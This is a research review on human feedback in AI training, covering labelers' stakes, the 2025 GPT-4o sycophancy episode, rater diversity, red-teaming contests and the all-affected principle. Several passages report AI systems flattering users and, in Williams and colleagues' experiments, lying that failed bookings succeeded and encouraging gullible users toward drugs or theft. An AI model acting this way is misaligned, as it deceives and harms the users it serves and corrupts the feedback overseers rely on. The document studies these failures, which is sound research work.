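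News reports of workers sabotaging AI mostly concern resistance to using AI at work, not dishonest feedback to a model in training. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. A significant share of employees said they were trying to sabotage their company's introduction of AI. Moneywise, apparently describing the same survey of 2,400 office workers, reports that some had deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective. Among those who admitted sabotage, 30% gave fear of losing their job as the main reason. Fortune (2026) describes another survey, in which half of 1,005 American workers said they were actively resisting new AI tools.

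The Writer survey counted refusing to use a required tool and pasting company data into an unapproved chatbot as sabotage. Someone might do the second because she likes AI. These employees were also reacting to tools their employers had imposed on them, whereas labelers chose to work on AI and can lose that work if a reviewer rejects what they submit. The surveys make it plausible that some labelers would do bad work on purpose, but they don't show that any have.

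Labelers' own accounts point more to bad working conditions. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly received tasks without enough training, and the report attributes weaker results to this and to short time limits. A union has an obvious reason to blame employers instead of its members, but 86% of these workers also worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, so they could hardly afford to lose the job by doing it badly.

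Katya is only one person, but her case shows that an adverse stake may not affect someone's work. The idea of training a model to do her old job depressed her, but that job was already gone, so she had little left to protect. She also needed money for an apartment, and she enjoyed the work, which she said felt like having a real job. After the company abruptly canceled her first project, she worked on the next one until she had to sleep.

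There is therefore little direct evidence that adverse stakes make training data worse. Part of the reason may be that deliberately bad work looks much like rushed work, and people who do it have no reason to admit it. A developer could test for it by asking working financial advisers to review portfolios that contain planted mistakes, after telling a random half of them that firms like their own will be able to buy the finished AI. If those advisers missed more mistakes, the stake would be the likely cause. The test would not detect advisers who find every planted mistake but withhold other knowledge, such as what they know about nervous clients.

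Until someone runs it, a developer can reduce the risk by giving people with adverse stakes tasks where their interests help. An adviser who wants to prove that an AI can't replace her has a strong reason to look for its mistakes, much as Prendergast's unsympathetic tax inspector has to look for cheats. The developer can check whether the mistakes are real. Asking her for a complete account of how to do her job is riskier.

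### Taking the job to change the model

Some people may want to become labelers for the influence it gives them. People concerned about AI safety have proposed that supporters take labeling jobs to make models more careful, and that campaigners use online ads to tell existing labelers about the ethical importance of their choices.

A few recruits would barely change the result in a large pool. Suppose 10,000 labelers are evenly divided on whether an assistant should give detailed answers to questions about viruses. If 50 supporters replace 50 ordinary labelers and always choose the more cautious answer, that answer's share of the votes rises from 50% to 50.25%. If an advertising campaign persuades 1,000 of the existing labelers to do the same, the share rises to 55%. Nobody would have to lie in either case, so a strategyproof method would not prevent either shift.

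Whether this counts as strategic misreporting depends on what the developer asked for. If the developer wanted labelers' own opinions, a supporter who sincerely prefers caution is answering honestly, though she makes the pool less representative. If it wanted labelers to apply written guidelines and she ignores them to make the model safer, she is misreporting, even if her reasons are good. A company's supporters or a political party could use the same method for other ends.

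Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers already decide how much each outlook counts when they choose labelers, even if they don't realize it. A developer that lets anyone join gives more weight to whoever is most eager to influence the model. Choosing labelers at random from the people the model will serve would make it much harder for eager people to gain this extra weight, although those who accept the invitation may still differ from those who refuse.

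## Whether users are good judges of the models they live with

In April 2025, OpenAI tried to improve ChatGPT by training it on what its users liked, but withdrew the result within days. The people who click ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons live with the model they rate, unlike most paid labelers, so this failure suggests that exposure to a model isn't enough to make someone a good judge of it.

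### The update that test users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, that made the model more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the company scores answers on several things, such as whether they are correct, safe and in line with its written principles. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

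The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Before the model's release, a small number of ordinary users tried it in their own conversations, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of the in-house experts at OpenAI who tried it thought it felt "slightly off", though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It followed the users' response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

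By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The episode is ambiguous evidence against user feedback, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its early assessment was only that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something went wrong, and user feedback helped reveal the problem after the launch. But the test users had a real stake in the model, and their ratings didn't reveal the problem beforehand. The experts may have done a little better because they compared the model with principles they knew well, while a user rating an answer mostly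 has to decide whether she likes it.

### How people rate a flattering assistant

Later experiments found the same preference under controlled conditions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real quarrel and discuss it for eight turns with an AI. The AI took the side of half of them and disapproved of what the others had done. Compared with the others, people whose AI took their side were more certain that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers 0.46 points higher, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

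These participants had a personal interest in good advice because the quarrels were their own, but they still preferred flattery. In two companion experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. They also preferred flattering replies, by 0.64 and 0.90 points. Reading one reply is too different from having a whole conversation for this comparison to show that a real stake made people more discerning.

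In the imagined quarrels, Reddit users had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so the flattering reply was bad advice, at least by that standard. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, and some of those participants may well have been right.

An assistant can flatter people without being told to. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one given no special instructions, one told to flatter people mildly, and one told to flatter them strongly. When the researchers asked factual questions and then kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the version told to flatter strongly 8.7%.

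Then 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day workweek with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version the least respectful and the least satisfying, with an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The two flattering versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time. If users rate models this way, a developer who removed flattery from such a model would lower its ratings, though adding flattery wouldn't raise them.

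Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so none of these people knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, and people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good with all four.

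In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer can't tell from a thumbs-up whether a user meant that the AI understood them or that its advice was useful.

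People can recognize flattery when asked about it. In tests of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire covering traits such as uncritical agreement, people scored highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. A developer might therefore learn more by asking users whether the assistant agreed too readily than by asking whether they liked it.

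Flattery does not always lead people astray. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with a measurably sycophantic AI made people's decisions less extreme, contrary to the common fear that such an AI pushes people further in the direction they already lean.

### Training a model on approval

A model trained on users' approval can learn worse behavior than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using small models and users simulated by other language models. In one test, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through.

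In another test, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose 98 users each give a point for sensible advice and two each give a point for encouragement. A model earns 98 points if it gives everyone sensible advice, 2 if it encourages everyone, and 100 if it can tell the users apart and give each what they reward. The developer would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and might conclude that the model had improved. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the trained model scored the same as the original.

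Paid labelers are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will grade it, whereas a user reveals her hopes and weaknesses in the conversation she is about to rate. The older arguments for skin in the game don't address this problem, because they concern things like houses, which don't adapt to the person inspecting them. Training a separate assistant on each user's own feedback would keep that user's influence from being diluted, but Williams and colleagues expect it to make the manipulation worse.

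The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some tests, but in the booking test the assistant stopped lying about tickets and learned to talk people out of traveling instead.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiments couldn't show whether real users do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that might leave the user with false beliefs, or in which they handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. Severe cases were rare, but users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

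Users who had acted on the conversation, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written, gave ratings well below average, and many of them regretted what they had done. Users who had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, still gave ratings above average.

The method partly explains the low ratings, because the classifier often recognized these cases by the regret users expressed. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. Still, we would expect this pattern if people mark an assistant down only for harm they have noticed.

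A reward model trained on broader goals may not correct for this. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts written to invite the same kinds of behavior, and picked the answer the reward model scored highest from as many as 32. This did not make the behavior much more or less common.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users felt when they noticed that it was flattering them. Some lost motivation when they realized that their confidence in their work had been based on the flattery. Others valued the validation and thought it had helped them.

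### Rating an answer before it has consequences

A user's exposure can't help her judge an answer if she rates it before finding out how it worked out. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only one in the shop doesn't have it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest assistant tells her the truth, and she buys nothing. A dishonest assistant convinces her that the television is 90% likely to have 8K, so she buys it and expects a value of

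0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

If a customer buying a television rates both assistants at the checkout, the dishonest one scores 0.8 and the other scores 0, but if she waits until she has tried the television at home, the dishonest one scores −1 and the other still scores 0.

A bigger stake doesn't change the ranking. If the television mattered ten times as much to her, the dishonest assistant would still win at the checkout, by 8 to 0. The bigger stake would help only if it led her to check the resolution elsewhere first.

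In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a method that delays the rating. They trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products. A larger language model played the customers, who had to ask about those features. It went through a conversation, decided what to buy, and compared the service with that in another conversation. In ordinary training it made this comparison immediately, while in hindsight training it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

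With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two of three products had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and real value rose together. Assistants trained to help choose restaurants and online courses showed a similar pattern. Hindsight training on shopping alone also improved scores on general tests of truthfulness.

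The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two kinds of assistant. Each person rated it after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
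| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real value is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who spends $1,000 on a television when the cheapest suitable one costs $800 gets 0.8.

Participants at first rated the two assistants almost the same, although one was much worse. They had little at stake, since they were shopping for imaginary products to meet requirements the researchers had given them. This makes the result more informative, because learning the outcome lowered the worse assistant's rating by more than a point without changing anyone's stake.

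People who didn't buy anything had no new information when they gave their second rating. An assistant that talked customers out of a good purchase, as the booking assistant talked people out of traveling, might therefore keep its good ratings.

Simulated outcomes can be wrong too. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) caution that results from simulated economies are only as reliable as the model of how people behave. Liang and colleagues answer that an assistant can't alter the simulation by what it tells the customer, so errors in the simulation give it no reason to deceive anyone. But if the simulation wrongly predicts that ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners, the assistant will still learn to recommend the combination.

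Feedback based on real outcomes can also understate harms that are rare but serious. Suppose an assistant tells 100 patients on blood thinners that ibuprofen is fine, and two of them bleed badly. A week later, the other 98 have less back pain and give the advice a thumbs-up. The assistant gets 98% approval because each rating counts equally, however serious the outcome. Taleb and Sandis's fund manager benefits in a similar way, since his ruinous strategy looks good nine years out of ten. For rare harms, the developer still needs medical evidence or people who know the risk.

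### Voting after playing by the rules

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) also trained an AI to win people's approval, but the people voted after experiencing the results. In an online game, groups of four players received coins each round, and in most groups one player received more than the others. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a scheme then divided it among the players.

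Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 coins each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table shows how three standard schemes would divide the fund and, across all the games, how many players preferred the AI's scheme to each one.

| Scheme | Divides the fund | Richest player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI's scheme |
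|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

The AI's scheme was closest to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

Each group played ten rounds under the AI's scheme and ten under a rival scheme, then voted for one of them. The players knew beforehand that they would have to choose. They then played four more rounds for money under one of the two schemes, chosen by a lottery in which each scheme's chance equaled its share of the votes. The players had good reason to vote honestly, because each vote moved the chance by 25 percentage points and nobody could gain by voting against her real preference.

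Training the AI on live votes would have taken too long and cost too much. Koster and colleagues instead trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed, gave these simulated players a voting rule based on how people had voted, and trained the AI to win the simulated players' votes. They then tested the AI's scheme on new people.

Another AI, trained on simulated players who were perfectly rational, produced a less popular scheme. Of 736 people who tried both, 57.2% preferred the scheme based on human behavior. When players started with unequal amounts, the less popular scheme gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, and the richest player soon stopped contributing. The poorer players had three of the four votes and a reason to favor the scheme, but they had seen the fund shrink by the time they voted.

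The AI's scheme also beat human referees. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the AI's scheme. The referees had given the poorer players too little credit for contributing generously from what they had. The payment gave the referees a reason to please the voters but no information about how to do it, and they had much less practice than the AI.

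The scheme's popularity doesn't prove that it was fair, because votes mostly depended on how much players had received relative to their starting coins. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that this method could favor a majority at the expense of a minority. In the most unequal groups, the AI's scheme won only 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian one, though the difference was not reliable. Every group voted after playing and then had to play again, so we can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of a stake.

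The players' decision was also unusually easy. The game took about half an hour, and they could count their coins. The AI never spoke to them, so it could win their votes only through what it paid them, whereas a chatbot can also win approval by persuading a user that its advice is good.

### When a stake informs a judgment

The players' stake informed their judgment because they had received their coins before they voted. A user rating an answer still on her screen also has a stake, but any gain or loss from the answer will come later, so she can't yet use it to judge the answer's quality.

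Users don't always discover that a model misled them, even after time has passed. Some of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs had already lost money or damaged relationships by acting on them, and most still held those beliefs. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should catch advice that people come to regret, but it will miss cases where they are still misled and happy with the advice. A user's experience can improve her feedback only if she learns what happened and connects it with the answer she received.

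How soon a user can tell whether the assistant's answer was good depends on the question. A programmer can run the assistant's code and see within seconds whether it works, though a security flaw may stay hidden for years. A landlord who asks about a dispute over a worn carpet will find out whether the advice was good once the dispute is settled. Someone who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister may never find out.

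A developer could time its requests for feedback accordingly. It might ask the landlord two months later how much of the deposit he kept and whether the tenant challenged him. These are factual questions, so flattery would affect his answers less than if he were asked whether he was satisfied. But if the assistant helped him cheat the tenant, he may be even more satisfied in hindsight. Better timing helps people judge how an answer affected them, but the developer would still have to ask the tenant how it affected her.

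Some people have already experienced the consequences of the kind of advice they are rating. A patient who once bled after taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can compare a model's advice about the two drugs with what happened to her, without waiting to see how it turns out.

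## Whether affected people find faults that others miss

Experience like that of the patient who bled after taking ibuprofen would be most valuable in red-teamers and safety raters (the labelers who judge whether an answer is harmful), because a fault they all miss can reach every user.

The patient belongs to an affected group, has experienced the harm, and may expect to use the model. A person can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Someone who started taking a blood thinner yesterday belongs to the group but has never had a bleed from it, while a nurse may have treated many bleeds without taking the drug herself. Either may or may not plan to use the model. Most of the research compares people who belong to a group with people who don't, without separating the effects of having experienced the harm or expecting to use the model.

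### Knowing more or being stricter

People who report more harm aren't necessarily better at recognizing it. Suppose 20 of 100 comments are harmful, and a rater flags 14 of them along with 8 harmless ones. If she became stricter, she might flag 17 harmful comments but also 20 harmless ones. If she learned more about the subject, she might flag 17 harmful comments and still only 8 harmless ones.

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 comments that were prejudiced against disabled people and 25 that weren't. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate how toxic the comments were on a ten-point scale. Disabled raters gave the prejudiced comments an average of 7.07, while non-disabled raters gave them 6.01. The two groups rated the other 25 about the same, so the difference seems to reflect knowledge and not just disabled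 raters being stricter about everything.

Even so, an average of 6.01 means that non-disabled people mostly noticed the harm but thought it milder than disabled people did. The researchers also found the comments partly by searching for posts in which disabled people complained about prejudice, so it is less surprising that disabled raters took the comments more seriously.

Members of a group can also recognize that something is harmless. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people rated 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. When posts were about women or about Black, Jewish or LGBTQ+ people, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none. When posts were about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

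Some of that 27.5% must be due to chance. If every rater, regardless of group, gave the usual verdict on a post 80% of the time, two groups of three would still reach different majority verdicts on about 19% of posts. But chance would produce roughly as many false alarms as missed harms, so the imbalance between them is better evidence of a real difference than the total.

The same reasoning weakens an older result. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings of 25,500 news comments by African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters from neither group. For each of the first two groups, the average rating differed from the third group's by at least one point on a four-point scale on about 12% of comments. But it was higher about as often as it was lower, and each average came from only five ratings, so chance probably explains much of the difference.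 It may not explain all of it, because 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned one of the groups, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages matched.

### Beliefs and experience

Group membership only roughly predicts what someone will notice. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of them anti-Black, and then measured the raters' attitudes. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts. By a rough conversion of the published figures, the rater's race accounted for about 1%, partly because only 13% of the participants were Black. Black participants gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59. A developer that recruited by race alone would therefore leave most of the disagreement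 unexplained.

Women tend to rate AI-generated images as more harmful than men do. *Just a strange pic* (2025) still found this difference after excluding sexual and gender-related images, so women's recognition of attacks on women apparently doesn't explain it.

Often seeing other people attacked may make someone flag fewer posts. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of 17,280 raters. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call posts toxic, while people who often saw toxic posts aimed at others were less likely to. Perhaps people with more experience can better tell hostility from rough talk, or perhaps they have just grown used to it. Seeing others attacked is also different from being attacked, so this result is weak evidence about people who were harmed themselves.

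### What trained reviewers miss

A developer's own safety experts usually know its rules far better than any outsider, but outsiders can still flag problems the experts don't. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 Americans of varied backgrounds judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In-house experts, who write guidelines for raters, judged them too. In 30% of the conversations (about 105), the experts saw a problem but most of the public raters didn't. In 4% (14), most of the public raters saw a problem but the experts didn't. Replacing the experts with a public vote would have been a mistake, at least by the company's standards, but adding a vote would have drawn attention to those 14 conversations.

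A majority vote can also hide what a smaller group knows. In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Seventy percent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. With groups this small, a gap that size would appear by chance in about 1 in 80 conversations, or roughly four of the 350. But the history of lynching in the United States makes chance an unlikely explanation.

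Yet across all 1,340 conversations in their analysis, Homan and colleagues found that race by itself made no clear difference to safety ratings. Both results make sense if special knowledge matters only on the few questions that require it, because it would then barely change an average over thousands of ratings.

Averages can hide the same problem when a developer uses AI models as judges. According to *AltRA-Test* (2026), four models passed a test of whether their ratings fit in with those of the whole DICES pool, but three of them failed when compared with only the Latinx raters. Those raters agreed with each other more than other groups did, which may have made the test harder to pass.

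The clearest case of trained reviewers missing something involves AI-generated images. In a public red-teaming challenge called Adversarial Nibbler, participants submitted prompts paired with images they considered unsafe, and raters trained in safety policy reviewed them. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) showed 1,000 of these pairs, favoring those that had divided the reviewers, to 637 people chosen for a balance of age, gender and ethnicity. Trained raters had often passed images that the new raters found harmful, especially images involving bias. Both the trained raters and two automatic filters had passed 307 of the 450 pairs in that category.

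Recruiting raters from particular groups had a benefit beyond adding general variety. In simulated panels of five, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 biased images that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. That is only about 5% or 6% of the category, but it is worth having if those images would otherwise reach the public.

We can't tell how much of the gap came from background and how much from training, because nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds. Rastogi and colleagues also had no outside standard of harm and treated the new raters' most common verdict as correct. They used the higher of each rater's scores for harm to herself and harm to others, which made a verdict of "harmful" more likely.

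### Red-teaming by background

An experiment at Google DeepMind, separate from the harvesting game, suggests that people's backgrounds matter more for recognizing a chatbot's faults than for finding them. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Each red-teamer received a rule that they had to get the chatbot to break. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, and members of that group made half of the attempts.

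Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members may still have found different faults, because a success rate counts new and familiar faults equally.

Raters then judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group said the rule had been broken in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 39%. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) The gap was clear for hate speech (50% versus 41%) but not for stereotypes. Members more often objected to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often excused an answer because it came with a disclaimer.

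Those reasons seem to reflect knowledge rather than strictness. But the researchers had told matched raters that members of a group were the best judges of harm to it, which may have encouraged them to flag more. If the result holds, a developer that can find only a few members of a small group should reserve them for judging and let anyone do the attacking.

STAR also gave raters a way to prevail without a majority. Each rater explained her verdict, and when two raters were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third read both explanations before deciding. Under this procedure, a patient who would lose a vote to nine healthy labelers would only have to convince the third rater.

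### What public contests look for

Opening red-teaming to the public doesn't guarantee that people will look for the faults users encounter. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from four sources by subject. One source was a three-day public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, which covered eight models. Another was ordinary conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly.

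| Source | Conversations | Share about everyday advice and recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-teaming | 3,767 | 0.5% |
| DEF CON public contest | 3,883 | 0.4% |
| STAR | 3,976 | 1.3% |
| Flagged by users | 3,165 | 30.1% |

Contestants at DEF CON spent much of their time on personal data, passwords and how the models were trained. Users complained far more about everyday advice, and also about software. The conversations came from different models, and red-teamers were told to look for serious harm, so the subjects were unlikely to match. Still, people who depend on a model evidently run into problems that few professionals or contestants look for. Users' ratings also miss some faults, such as flattery, so complaints can supplement red-teaming but not replace it.

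### Paying for each fault

A bounty pays an outsider for every fault the developer confirms. It gives her a strong stake in finding faults, but not in whether those faults matter. Suppose each fault earns $50, and in an hour a bounty hunter could either collect six variations on a familiar fault or look for a new and dangerous one with a 50% chance of success. She will collect the variations, because they earn $300, while looking for the new fault earns $25 on average.

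The developer can change this by refusing to pay for repeats, or by paying more for serious faults. If reporting a dangerous fault earned $1,000, an hour spent looking for one would earn $500 on average. But then someone has to decide which faults are serious. If the reviewer has never heard of the interaction between ibuprofen and blood thinners, the patient who reports it may get nothing.

STAR paid people for their time, so they had no reason to rush. Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewarding easily recognized harms can lead red-teamers to concentrate on the same weaknesses. They mention basing rewards on a fault's impact as one solution, though they knew of no one who had tried this with people red-teaming generative AI. A drawback of paying for time is that a red-teamer earns just as much if she finds nothing.

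Bounties work well for faults that anyone can confirm, such as a model revealing a password. When only some people can see why an answer is harmful, who reviews it matters more than how large the reward is.

### Asking people to judge from their own position

Recruiting people for their experience is of little use if they keep it out of their answers. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on labeling and concluded that workers with insecure jobs, to avoid losing pay, often give the answers they think the client wants.

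Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked for that experience directly. Thirty online workers rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, then marked the passages that had influenced them and explained how their own background had shaped their view. The researchers call this "reflexive annotating". They interviewed five of the workers afterwards.

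Some workers drew on their own experience. One said the task was easy because it dealt with discrimination she had known since childhood. Others used their imagination, like a man who had never faced discrimination in hiring but said he could easily put himself in the place of someone who had. A developer reading only their ratings couldn't have told who was drawing on experience and who was imagining it.

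People can only partly imagine how members of another group would judge something. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that people predicted the judgments of their own gender better than those of the other, and that women were especially inaccurate about men. A language model's predictions were about equally accurate for both genders. The paper therefore suggests using a model when a developer can't recruit members of the relevant group, although a model can predict only the kinds of judgment that somebody has already expressed.

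At least one worker changed her mind on reflection. She had called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude people who spoke English perfectly as a second language. But personal experience didn't always lead to a judgment about fairness. A skincare slogan promising "flawless fairness" pleased one woman because she disliked her own skin, while another took it as an insult to her looks, and neither reaction settles whether the slogan was fair.

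The work also upset some people. One man said that remembering his childhood could make him emotional, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman worried about who would see her answers. Some workers apparently avoided the discomfort by writing very little, in one case a single word.

Workers earned £9 an hour and took 32 minutes on average for each set of two judgments, so a set cost about £4.80 and 500 judgments would cost £1,200. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally difficult questions. They didn't measure whether it improved the ratings, so a developer would be paying for richer explanations and asking people to relive painful experiences without knowing whether the trained model would benefit.

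### Whether expecting to use the model adds anything

None of these comparisons varied whether raters expected to use the model. A disabled rater may have been more alert because she knew more about prejudice, or because she imagined that a tool built on her answers would be used to moderate her own conversations.

In a 2023 ultimatum-game experiment, Treiman and colleagues varied only whether participants had a personal stake in the model they trained, and found no significant difference. But rejecting an unfair offer takes no special knowledge, so the result may not carry over to finding faults.

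Researchers could test this directly by asking patients on blood thinners and people who don't take them to review the same medical answers from an AI assistant, some containing errors planted by a pharmacist. They would tell a random half of each group, truthfully, that those people would later have to rely on the assistant. If patients caught more errors than the other group whether or not they expected to use the assistant, their knowledge would be the likely reason. If, in both groups, the people who expected to use it caught more errors than those who didn't, the stake itself would be helping.

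## Public input into the rules for AI systems

Many people would think that patients on blood thinners should have a say in how an assistant answers questions about their medicines, because they are the ones who could bleed if an answer is wrong. That belief is about fairness rather than the quality of training data, so a test showing that these patients catch no more errors than anyone else wouldn't refute it.

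### Who should have a say

In political philosophy, the all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017) argues in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that people without a say in the decisions that significantly affect them are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. Democracies only partly satisfy the principle, because they limit votes to the citizens of a territory. In their introduction to a book on the principle, Fung and Gray describe people whose interests are deeply affected by a decision but who have no democratic way to influence it. A nurse in Kenya who relies on an American company's AI assistant is in this position, because she can't vote for the company's directors or for the government that regulates it.

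The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a rule affects, while a narrower principle would give one only to the people the rule binds. For example, a rule that forbids an assistant to help landlords invent carpet damage restricts a landlord who uses the assistant. The rule could also save his tenant's deposit, so the all-affected principle gives her a say even if she never uses the assistant.

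The principle also gives people a reason to exclude others. Katya will never practice her English with the model whose conversations she grades, so on this view she has no claim to decide how it should treat learners, however well she does the job. Coyne, by contrast, bases a labeler's authority on representative selection.

It is hard to work out whom a decision affects because, as Goodin (2007) points out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, this depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who gets to vote. For example, if an assistant's users vote on whether it may exaggerate damage, tenants lose money only if the users allow it, so nobody can tell before the vote whether tenants should have a say.

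Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since voters could put new proposals on the agenda, he concludes that the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. A developer could approximate that by surveying a sample of the world's population. But the principle would then no longer give the developer a reason to favor patients over healthy people, because some possible decision might affect any of them. In a later paper, *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) adds that even in an ideal world with no limit on who could vote, there should be limits on what they could vote on.

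Weighting votes is one way to give patients more influence. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, consider whether a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects her. Suppose 20 of an assistant's 1,000 users take blood thinners, and a rule about drug interactions matters 50 times as much to each of them as to anyone else. Equal voting gives them 2% of the votes, while proportional voting gives them a narrow majority, with 1,000 votes to the other users' 980. But someone has to measure how much the rule matters to each person, and people who want more votes have a reason to exaggerate.

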